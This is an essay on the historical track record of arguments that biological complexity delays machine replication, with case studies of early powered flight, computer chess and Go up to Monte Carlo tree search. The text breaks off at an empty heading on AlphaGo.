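# Arguments that biological complexity puts machine replication far away: their track record

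## What a complexity argument claims and how to score it

The complexity argument is the inference that because nature's way of doing something is so complex, machines will not do it soon. Scientists, engineers and philosophers have applied it to flight, chess, Go, vision, speech, protein folding, translation and movement. Most of those disputes now have an outcome, so the argument has a track record. The record matters because people still apply the argument to the brain as a whole and to general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

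### The argument in three steps

Put in full, for some ability X, the argument goes like this:

1. A living system does X by complex means (the complexity step).
2. A machine must reproduce that complexity to do X (the necessity step).
3. Reproducing it will take a long time (the delay step).

Therefore machines will not do X soon.

The conclusion follows only if all of these hold. If the living system does X simply, engineers have nothing intricate to reproduce. If X has an easier solution, the intricacy of nature's solution need not delay them. And if a machine does need the complexity, engineers may still achieve it quickly by copying specimens or by letting a computer search for a working design.

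A forecast can still be right when a step in its argument is wrong. X may take a long time for a reason nobody mentioned, such as cost, so the forecast and the argument need separate scores.

The complexity step is usually the easiest to support, since anyone can point to the anatomy. How much it supports by itself is another matter. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argued that the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, because evolution tends to produce complicated organs whether or not a simple design would also work. A brain ten times larger would cost ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth harder. Selection therefore favours a compact, clever brain even if a big, simple one could do the same work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, makes the point exact. Let C be the observation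 that the living system is complex:

$$\frac{P(\text{soon}\mid C)}{P(\text{late}\mid C)}=\frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{late})}\times\frac{P(C\mid\text{soon})}{P(C\mid\text{late})}$$

If we would see C about equally often whether machines do X soon or late, the last fraction is close to one and the odds hardly change. The fraction is probably not exactly one, because engineers can copy a simple mechanism outright, and finding a complicated one rules out that easy route. Complexity is therefore weak evidence, which is why Kokotajlo asks anyone who argues from a property of the brain to show that AI needs the property and will not soon acquire it.

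### Five things people call complexity

"Complex" covers at least five different obstacles:

- A vast search space, meaning a huge set of possible answers, moves or shapes that contains the right one. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements, counting illegal ones.
- Many interacting parts. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, roughly defined a complex system as a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way"; the brain, with its billions of connected neurons, is the usual example.
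- A long evolutionary history. Animals had hundreds of millions of years to get good at moving over rough ground.
- Dependence on broad knowledge. To translate "the bank raised its rates", a translator has to know that lenders set rates and rivers do not.
- Formal hardness, a mathematical property of a problem. Sorting data points into the tightest possible groups is hard in this sense.

An argument can shift from one of these to another unnoticed, even though they bear on the three steps differently. A vast search space delays a machine only if the machine must search most of it. A long evolutionary history shows how long variation and selection took, but deliberate design may be much faster. An imaginary sceptic in Kokotajlo's essay replies that engineers may have to repeat evolution's search by breeding whole populations of designs, which would cause a real delay. Broad knowledge makes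 the best case for the necessity step, because a machine without it will get the sentence wrong however it works inside. But the machine might acquire that knowledge in several ways, some much quicker than typing it in.

People easily read too much into a proof of formal hardness. Computer scientists sort problems by how the time to solve them grows with their size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains the two best-known classes in its column of 3 December 2026. The class P holds the problems that a computer can solve in time growing no faster than n^k, where n is the number of objects involved and k is some constant. The class NP holds the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Breaking a large number into its prime factors is in NP, since multiplying the factors together confirms the answer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast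 method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows such a method, and most researchers believe none exists, but the question, called P versus NP, is still open.

Nobody, then, has a method that is fast on *every possible case*. That is a limit on the worst case, which can be a poor guide to ordinary cases. Roughgarden's *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2018) gives a famous example from linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. (Linear programming is not NP-hard, but it shows the gap between worst and ordinary cases well.) In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed cases on which the standard technique, the simplex method, takes time exponential in the number of variables. In practice, the simplex method routinely solves problems with millions of variables.

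Clustering, the sorting of data points into groups, is NP-hard in almost all its natural forms, but simple programs regularly find the sensible groups in real data. Roughgarden offers a partial explanation. For several standard versions of the problem, known methods are guaranteed to find the best grouping quickly if it is so clear that it stays the best even when each distance between points is stretched by any factor from one to two. The hard cases look more like random scatter, where no grouping means much.

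None of this makes NP-hard problems easy in general. *NP-hard does not mean easy*, a newsletter essay drawing on work at Google, disputes the common remark that modern software has "basically solved" them. The people who use that software know its limits. Aaronson (2005) likewise notes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that known methods solve some cases quickly and get stuck on others.

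Living systems face the same worst case. Aaronson tested the folk claim that a soap film between two glass plates will settle into the shortest network joining a set of pegs. Finding that network is an NP-hard problem. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs but often did not with more, and dipping the same pegs twice could produce different networks.

When a living system handles an NP-hard problem every day, either it settles for less than the best answer or it meets only the easier cases. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (Bryngelson and colleagues, 1994) describes this choice for proteins, the chains of amino acids that fold into working shapes in the cell. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, so natural chains either stop at some other shape or belong to a subset, picked out by selection, that can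 reach the lowest one in reasonable time. *Computational Complexity of the Landscape I* (2006) adds that random artificial chains generally do not fold properly. A machine that predicts the shapes of natural proteins has to handle only the chains nature uses. A proof about all possible chains does not rule out such a machine, but it also does not show that anyone will find a method soon.

### Matching the function and copying the mechanism

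The necessity step amounts to the claim that a machine cannot match a living system's function without copying its mechanism. A machine matches the function if it produces the same result by any means, and copies the mechanism if it reproduces how the living system produces that result. For example, a pocket calculator can do the same long division as a clerk without copying how the clerk's brain works.

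Researchers who try to measure AI mostly judge it by function. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, list ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and propose scoring what a system accomplishes in each, not how it does so. They cite the vision scientist David Marr for this distinction. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how people define general AI, treats whether human-like results require human-like processes as an open empirical question, and concludes that a definition should not settle it in advance. That seems right, because if "seeing" meant "seeing the way an eye and brain do it", the necessity step would be true by definition and no camera could be evidence against it.

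The same study summarises computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is that building human-like processes into AI pleases researchers but works less well than general methods that improve with more computation. If the lesson holds everywhere, the necessity step is nearly always false. But Sutton drew the lesson largely from chess, Go, speech and vision, so it is one interpretation of the track record, not separate evidence.

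Sometimes the goal is to copy the mechanism itself. If someone wants to simulate a worm's nervous system, a robot that moves like a worm doesn't meet that goal. In such cases the necessity step is true by definition, and only the delay is open to dispute.

People can also define the function more or less broadly. A program that transcribes dictation does one thing a human listener does, but it may not understand a joke in what it transcribes. A narrower definition is easier for a machine to meet, which weakens the sceptic's case.

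### Machines that learn

Many of the later machines in the record are neural networks, and it is hard to say whether their solutions were engineered or found. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units arranged in layers, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training means showing the network many examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. In a network for images, the first layers may learn to detect edges, and deeper layers combine those into patterns such as faces (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), without anyone writing a rule for either.

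Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The same report estimates that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's digest, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A computer doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many.

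The delay step depends partly on how complexity gets into a machine. When programmers write the rules by hand, they can add complexity only as fast as they can understand and code it. When a machine is trained, much of the complexity comes from the data, and the pace depends on computers and examples as well as insight. A forecaster who considered only hand-written rules could be right about how much complexity a task needs and still predict a date that is far too late.

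Researchers often judge whether a machine has matched people by using a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which they score systems and sometimes humans. Human parity is a score equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated benchmark, so the choice of group matters a good deal. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. A system that scores above the median of that sample has matched at least half of it, but may still be far below a chess grandmaster or a professional interpreter.

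Systems also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap" and attribute it partly to test questions appearing in the training data and partly to the narrowness of the tasks. The date when a machine reached parity on a benchmark is therefore best read as the earliest defensible date for matching the function.

### Scoring a claim

Five questions are enough to score a case:

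1. Who made the claim, and when?
2. Did the claim come with a date?
3. What would count as matching the living system?
4. When did a machine first do that?
5. Which of the three steps failed, and which held?

Using the original statement of the claim keeps an opponent's paraphrase out of the record. The claimant's own test, if there was one, should decide whether a machine counts as a match. Otherwise, the fair choice is the test that people in the field accepted. A scorer who picks the test after seeing the result can make either side win.

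To find the failed step, we have to look at how the machine works. If it matched the function by other means, the necessity step failed. If it needed the complexity and engineers supplied it quickly, the delay step failed. If no machine has yet matched the living system, the forecast has held so far, but that alone doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

Dates cause the most trouble in scoring. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found many of them too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would be at 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 gave no standard of reliability.

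A claim that machines will not do something "soon" is even vaguer, because it sets no deadline. Suppose a critic says in 1960 that a machine will not do X for a long time, and a machine does X in 1990. The critic was right if "a long time" meant ten years and wrong if it meant fifty. Before 1990, nobody could have marked the critic wrong. Predictions that something will happen raise the opposite problem, because they may still come true after they are graded. An earlier Open Philanthropy review, updated in 2017, describes a panel of eight experts who judged 100 old forecasts on a five-point scale that included "Not Yet", for things that had not happened but still might.

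Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast can still be judged when every reasonable reading of it gives the same verdict. By that rule, a machine that does X two years after someone said "not soon" refutes the claim, but one that arrives twenty-five years later leaves it unsettled. A forecast of "never" is easier to score because a single machine that does X refutes it, although no amount of waiting can prove it.

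Even forecasters who give a date rarely say how confident they are. Muehlhauser points out that without stated confidence levels, we can count hits and misses but cannot tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. A forecaster who was right half the time did well if each forecast carried 50% confidence, but badly if each carried 90%. Even the count is suspect, because people remember the most spectacular misses best.

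## Birds and flying machines, to 1903

One of the best-remembered wrong predictions is an unsigned New York Times editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, published on 9 October 1903. It mocked an attempt two days earlier by Charles Manly to fly a full-sized, engine-driven aeroplane off a launching track over the Potomac River. His employer Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had designed the machine. It travelled about a hundred yards and fell into the water.

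### A million years or more

The editorial writer argued from the history of birds. A bird flies well because many generations have shaped its muscles for flight, and Langley was trying to do the same with worse material "by a single act of creative genius". The writer also thought that living matter helps its own development, since a bird that needs to fly keeps trying until it can, while a machine only obeys the laws acting on it. If a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly easily, and a bird with no wings needed ten thousand, the writer estimated that mathematicians and mechanics working together continuously might produce a real flying machine in one million to ten million years.

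The passage contains all three steps of the complexity argument and, unusually, a date. The date is partly a joke. The writer gave no reason for assuming that flying machines would take a thousand times as long to develop as birds, and the biology is poor, because birds did not get wings by trying. Still, the passage clearly did not predict a flight that winter. Orville and Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, flew at Kitty Hawk on 17 December, 69 days after the editorial, according to Funnell's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years* (2025). In the meantime, Langley's second attempt had failed on 8 December, and two days later another editorial in the newspaper, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), urged him to stop wasting his time and money on flying machines.

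The writer's main mistake was to estimate how fast engineers would progress from the pace of evolution, which needs a generation for each round of changes. The Wrights made thousands of glides between 1900 and 1903 and could rebuild the glider whenever they learned something.

### Newcomb's demonstration

The eminent American astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more careful case in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), arguing that a machine able to carry even one man at will would require some new metal or some new force. He returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, 56 days before the Wrights flew, and later reprinted most of that essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

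Optimists such as the engineer Octave Chanute pointed to birds. In *Experiments in Flying*, he wrote that birds proved daily that flight was possible, and that scientists' reasons for ruling out human flight were not conclusive if motors became light enough. Newcomb replied that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". He argued that a flying machine, unlike a bird, has no brain of its own and must carry a man to guide it, which adds about 150 pounds of dead weight. He also argued that no engine could pull and push as flexibly as a muscle. Because an aeroplane stays up only while it moves, he could not see how it would land safely, and he expected any breakdown in the air to be fatal.

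Newcomb's main objection was geometric. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and in 1901 he expected the first successful one to be the work of a watchmaker and to "carry nothing heavier than an insect". Langley had already refuted this. In May 1896 he flew an unpiloted, engine-driven model of substantial size for 3,300 feet, according to Monash University's chronology of his work.

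The geometry itself is correct, but it does not lead where Newcomb took it. The lift on a wing is

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^{2}\,S\,C_L$$

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C_L a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Multiply every dimension by k, and weight grows as k³ while area grows as k². Lift can still match weight if v² grows as k, so a machine twice the size has to fly about 41% faster. Power is drag times speed, and for a fixed shape drag is a roughly fixed fraction of weight, so the larger machine also needs about 41% more power per kilogram. That is a real cost, but an engine builder can meet it. Newcomb knew that speed could substitute for area. He also conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that his law bound only machines of the same design, and that a builder could escape it by combining many small lifting units instead of enlarging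 one.

Newcomb considered his demonstration as complete as any proof of a physical fact could be. He claimed only that no combination of *known* materials, machinery and forces could carry men *long distances*, which is narrower than people remember. The Wrights' best flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, too short to refute him. Harry Atwood's 1911 flight from St. Louis to New York did refute him, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's verdict against him. Newcomb had suggested that a metal a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity might rescue the idea, but neither had been needed.

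Newcomb's case against flight was only partly an argument from complexity. His points about muscles and nerves were of that kind, but the scaling law is physics and would apply just as well if birds were simple. Many Americans dismissed the first reports from Kitty Hawk, and *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the public's reaction, attributes this partly to scientists like Newcomb having explained in print why such a flight was impossible.

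### Engines and muscles

A flying machine's engine has to lift its own weight, so it needs a high power-to-weight ratio. The inventor Hiram Maxim spent about $100,000 on a steam-powered flying machine. According to *The Dominion of the Air*, he assumed in the early 1890s that a flying machine needs a motor with at least as much power for its weight as a bird has.

The Wrights' engine can be checked against that standard. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), puts its weight at 140 to 180 pounds, a range that partly reflects which accessories people counted. Orville Wright calculated that it gave 12.05 horsepower during the first flight. At the heavier weight, which is 81.6 kg,

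$$\frac{12.05\times 746\ \text{W}}{81.6\ \text{kg}}\approx 110\ \text{W/kg}$$

and at the lighter one the ratio is about 140 W/kg.

Maxim estimated that a goose carries about 150 pounds per horsepower, or 11 watts per kilogram of goose. If flight muscle makes up about a fifth of the bird, the muscle delivers roughly 55 W/kg in steady flight. Birds work much harder at take-off. The Wright engine therefore probably produced more power per kilogram than the muscle of a cruising goose, but not necessarily more than that of a goose taking off. The figure for parity with bird muscle depends on the type of flight, and the highest is at least two or three times the lowest.

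Kokotajlo based his account of flight on this parity. He first guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable, the one whose growth determines when a task becomes feasible, and then found that the Wright engine's ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect power and weight figures for engines throughout the period, especially those built before 1910. The resulting graph shows the ratio rising over time, with the first flight at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that engine power determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, although who invented it depended on insight and experiment.

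Kokotajlo acknowledged gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight figures for many engines, though Kokotajlo thought that histories would have mentioned any that were far ahead of their time. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engine's power for its weight. Kokotajlo guessed that the engine was about half of that weight, and checked that the two best steam points did not need the correction. The level for birds comes from one species. He argued that halving or doubling it would leave the graph looking much the same, which is true of the overall picture, but the change would matter more when reading a year from the graph. He called the case weak evidence about AI and wanted a wider study of machines with a natural counterpart.

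### Langley had the better engine

Langley's engine produced at least five times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights', but the Wrights flew first, so engine power was not all that mattered. In a March 1903 letter quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*, Manly, who rebuilt Langley's engine, reported that "the engine proper" weighed 120 pounds and gave 52 horsepower on test, or about 710 W/kg. According to Google Arts & Culture, no engine in the world had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906.

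Other builders had strong engines too. Chanute (1904) surveyed the field a few months after Kitty Hawk and gave figures for Maxim and for Clément Ader, a French inventor with army funding. The table compares them with Langley and the Wrights. Its last column of numbers is the machine's total weight divided by its horsepower, so a high value means the machine needs little power to stay up.

| Machine | Horsepower | Engine weight, lb per hp | Machine weight, lb per hp | Result |
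|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 363 | – | 22 | Broke free of its guard rail and crashed |
| Ader, 1897 | 40 | 7 | 27 | Army ended funding over poor balance |
| Langley, 1903 | 52 | 2.3 | – | Fell into the river twice |
| Wrights, 1903 | 12 | 12–15 | 62 | Flew |

The Wrights' engine was the heaviest for its power of the three whose weights are given here, though Ader's figure of 7 pounds may leave out the boiler and water. Chanute thought Maxim, Ader and Langley failed because their machines lacked stability.

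People have disagreed about why Langley's machine failed. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, a chapter from an early history of aviation, holds that later work proved the machine fully capable of flight and that only accidents at launch stopped it. Chanute, writing at the time, also blamed the launching gear and did not think the failures proved the machine worthless. But he suspected from newspaper photographs that Langley had simply enlarged his models, which would have made the full-sized craft very frail. The National Air and Space Museum's description, reproduced in *Langley Aerodrome A*, also says that he enlarged them, and calls this a grave error because neither the structure nor the controls of the models suited a full-sized aircraft. Even after a perfect launch, Manly would have been flying a type of machine he had never practised on.

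The Wrights worked in the opposite order, starting with control and leaving the engine until last. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers that people already knew how to build light enough engines. He said the unsolved part was "inability to balance and steer", and *The Wright Brothers* quotes him adding that flapping is only a small part of what a bird has to attend to. The brothers explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they tilted the right and left wings to different angles to keep the machine level, and used an adjustable horizontal rudder in front. They practised on gliders, with gravity as the motor, and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Hobbs relates that they began the engine shortly before Christmas 1902 and had it running in about two months, with little experience and a poorly equipped workshop.

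Their aerodynamic work also reduced the power they needed. A letter quoted in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* gives the weight of their machine as 338.6 kg, or about 746 pounds, which works out to 62 pounds per horsepower. At Maxim's 22 pounds per horsepower, the same engine could have held up only about 265 pounds, including its own weight. A forecaster in 1890 who knew exactly how engines would improve would still have had to guess how good the wings and propellers would be.

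Engine power does explain why nobody flew much earlier. By Chanute's figures, the steam engine that drove Henri Giffard's balloon in 1852 weighed 154 pounds per horsepower with its fittings, and the electric motor of a French army balloon in 1885 weighed about 130. Neither could have lifted even its own weight on the Wrights' wings, but Ader's 1897 engine probably could have. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade therefore holds up fairly well, since flight required enough power, and capable people solved control within a few years of having it. But a machine with an engine five times better than the Wrights' still failed because its pilot could not control it, so the date of parity was a poor predictor of which year or which project would succeed.

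This also shows which parts of the bird's complexity mattered. The Wrights flew without feathers, muscles or flapping, so the necessity step failed for those features. They did need the bird's constant correction of its balance, but they supplied it with movable surfaces and a trained human pilot, so for control the delay step failed.

### What birds still do better

Birds remain ahead of aircraft on some measures. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compared two animals with nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). One measure was mass times distance per unit of energy. A wandering albatross scores 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule and a Boeing 747-400 scores 0.39 to 0.83, so the bird is roughly two to eight times as efficient. The Wright Flyer averaged 0.042, about a fiftieth of the albatross's score,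 which would starve an animal but was workable for a machine that people could refuel.

The other measure, distance alone per unit of energy, favours anything light. A monarch butterfly covers 100,000 to 600,000 metres per kilojoule, at least 3,000 times as far as the best machine in the sample, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic. According to *flights of wonder*, a post about the project, a monarch can probably fly 100 km on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. But several aircraft beat the butterfly on the first measure. The researchers chose their cases informally and left out energy that the animals gain from the wind. Neither the animals nor the machines evolved or were designed purely to do well on these measures.

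A later entry, AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), overstates the efficiency of that solar-powered, unmanned aircraft. It gives a score of 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule, far above any albatross, because it counts the energy of only one battery charge for a 26-day flight and ignores the sunlight that kept recharging the battery. Allowing one full charge per day lowers the score to about 4.3, and counting the solar power that went straight to the motors would lower it further, to somewhere near the albatross's.

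## Chess and Go, 1957 to 2026

Board games test the complexity argument more cleanly than flight does, because everyone accepts beating the best human player as the standard. Early predictions were wrong in both directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon forecast that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it, but this took forty. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that strong chess depends on a kind of human insight that digital computers lack, but a computer without that insight later beat the champion.

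### Simon's ten years and Dreyfus's doubts

Simon wrote his talk with Allen Newell, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had already written a program that proved theorems in logic using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. Other programs played fair checkers and rudimentary chess. Simon inferred that intuition and insight were no longer exclusively human. Contrary to the complexity argument, he thought an expert's mysterious judgement could be reduced to rules that a programmer could write down.

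Simon never retracted his chess forecast, although it came true thirty years after the date he had named. In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called it and three companion forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Dreyfus (1965) wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was a fair description of the programs of 1965, though people later treated it as a failed prediction. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In 1967, Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack Six, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt. According to van den Herik (2018), in *Computer chess*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert, who had arranged the game, remarked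 that it showed only that Dreyfus was not good at chess. Mac Hack had scored half a point from five games in its first tournament.

Dreyfus did make a stronger claim, though without a date. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and Go in one he called "complex-formal", where the rules are exact but the possibilities are too many to list. He thought digital computers could handle this area only to a small extent, and that significant progress would require computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He never wrote that no machine would beat a champion. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert nevertheless read him as holding that machines can play checkers but not chess, which is a little blunter but not unreasonable.

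Dreyfus's main evidence was a chess player's spoken commentary on a game. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then worked through possible moves, which he called "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece against every possible defender. Dreyfus concluded that the whole board shapes what looks interesting to a player, without the player examining it piece by piece. Programs had no equivalent, and their heuristics either threw away some good moves or left too many to examine.

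He also thought the way programs judged positions was circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who has the initiative and whether either side threatens checkmate, and a programmer can define those things only by referring to other pieces in danger. He argued that a program that avoids this circularity with a fixed, simple definition will play crudely, and one that tries to take everything into account will never finish.

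Zeilberger (2016), in *Opinion 149*, recalls a popular 1964 book in which the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that a machine might one day beat the world champion at checkers, but never at chess.

### How Deep Blue won

A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, so that the possibilities branch like a tree. If a player has *b* moves to choose from at each turn and the program looks *d* turns ahead, the tree ends in *b*^*d* positions. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) put *b* at about 35 for chess and 200 for Go. Looking fourteen turns ahead therefore gives

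$$35^{14}\approx 4\times10^{21}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 200^{14}\approx 1.6\times10^{32}$$

Whole games are far worse. Jonathan Schaeffer and two colleagues, who built a Go program at the University of Alberta, give slightly higher figures in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*: about 40 choices a turn in chess and a game of 50 moves, against 250 choices and 350 moves in Go. Chess players count one move by each side as a single move, so 50 moves make 100 turns:

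$$40^{100}\approx10^{160}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 250^{350}\approx10^{839}$$

No computer can list either tree. Chess programs cope by pruning the tree and by stopping early.

The standard pruning method is called alpha–beta. If the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move would let the opponent win a queen, it can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies no longer matter. As van den Herik recounts, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that the method always returns the same value as the full search. At best, when the program examines the strongest moves first, it looks at only about the square root of the number of end positions. For fourteen turns of chess that is 35^7, or 64 billion, close to the 50 or 60 billion that The New York Times reported. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second,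 could get through that many in about five minutes.

When the search stops, a formula called an evaluation function scores each position it has reached. The formula usually starts by counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, then adjusts for where the pieces stand and how safe the king is. The program then picks the move that leads to the best score it can force.

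With this combination Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, takes that date as the start of a long public argument. Many commentators insisted that Deep Blue's search was entirely unlike what went on in Kasparov's head, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*. They were right, and that difference is what matters for the complexity argument. Deep Blue counted out nearly everything, so it didn't need to zero in on the undefended rook. It didn't need a subtle definition of danger either, because the capture of an endangered piece usually turned up a few turns further down the tree, where even a crude count of material would register it. Dreyfus had assumed that simple scoring means crude play, but a deep enough search can make up for simple scoring.

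So the necessity step failed for chess. Simon had relied on a version of it too, since he expected programs to win by using the rules of thumb that human masters use. He and Dreyfus disagreed about whether anyone could write those rules down. The approach that eventually won was already doing well in the 1960s. In a telegraph match in 1966 and 1967, a Moscow program that searched every move beat a more selective Stanford program 3–1. Dreyfus himself had observed in a footnote that programs without heuristics had done at least as well in every comparison of the two approaches.

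Expert forecasts just before the match varied a good deal. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted telling his AI students a year earlier that computers were many years from challenging the best players. The forecasts of David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, were much more accurate. In 1968 he bet two leading AI researchers £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. His later article, "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?", gave 1997 as the first year it would happen. Its title suggests that he was projecting growth in the amount of search computers could do, which decided the outcome.

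### Why Go was supposed to take a century

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Eleven weeks after Deep Blue's win, The New York Times explained why the same approach would not work for Go. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", said Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, "maybe even longer". He added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program in a few months.

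David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Even with good pruning, looking fourteen turns ahead leaves about 10^16 positions to examine, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to choose one move.

A worse difficulty was that nobody knew how to score the positions at the end of the search. All stones are alike, there is no king, and a single well-placed stone can let a player capture a large structure of the opponent's. Experts sense whether a group of stones is "alive", meaning safe from capture, or "dead", meaning beyond saving. A program would therefore need to recognise subtle patterns and draw on the intuitive knowledge that the newspaper called "the hallmark of human intelligence".

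Results on a small board suggest that Go was hard for programs more because its positions are difficult to score than because there are so many of them. Go on a board of 9 lines by 9 has about 10^38 positions, fewer than chess. Yet no program beat a world-class player on that board on equal terms until 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue's win at chess. Programmers had put more effort into chess, which explains some of the delay, but a forecast based on the number of positions would still have wrongly placed the 9-by-9 Go win before the chess win.

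Fotland was trying to give his program human knowledge directly. It recognised some 1,100 patterns and had about 200 strategic notions, such as attacking a weak group, which let it consider only five or ten of the roughly 200 moves available. Adding this knowledge was slow. A Taiwanese foundation had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion. The offer was due to expire in 2000, and programmers hoped it would be extended by another century or two.

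Levy's forecasts for Go were mixed. He correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and from then on he repeatedly said that world-champion level would take until about 2035. He gave two reasons in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*: the number of moves, and the fact that strong players often cannot explain why one position is better than another. They may say that one side has "better shape", which other strong players understand but a programmer cannot use. Levy asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge from experts.

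That is a complete complexity argument, and a good one, since the only known way to give a program the skill was slow.

### Playing at random

The first real advance avoided the skill altogether. Around 2005 researchers began applying a method called Monte Carlo tree search to Go. In its simplest form the program knows only the rules, and it judges a position by playing it out to the end many times with random moves for both sides. If random games won after move A come to 73% and after move B to 54%, A looks better. Schaeffer and his colleagues break the method into four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

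1. Start at the current position and follow promising branches of the tree down to its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves until the game ends.
3. Record the win or loss at every position along the branch, and forget the random moves themselves.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

The program has to divide its time between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule is to follow the move *i* with the highest value of

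$$\frac{w_i}{n_i}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where *w*ᵢ is the number of wins in *n*ᵢ trials of that move, *N* is the number of trials of all moves, and *c* sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for a neglected move and shrinks as trials accumulate. When time is up, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, since a high percentage can be luck. A move that won 7 of 10 random games has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, while one that won 65,000 of 100,000 has an error of about 0.15.

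On 22 August 2009 the Alberta program, Fuego, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, on the 9-by-9 board. On the full board a program called Crazy Stone later beat a top professional after a head start of four stones, which put it at about the level of a very good amateur. Schaeffer had once thought a computer would not beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime, but he now found it plausible that one soon would. Anyone with a 1997 forecast should have shortened it considerably after these results, but Levy seems not to have revised his.

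Random play also partly refuted the necessity step. Fotland had said that a program must "play smart like a person", but programs with almost no knowledge of Go now played far better than his had in 1997. Progress slowed after the first few years, however, and the Alberta group found that programs played better when a little knowledge made their random moves less random.

### AlphaGo

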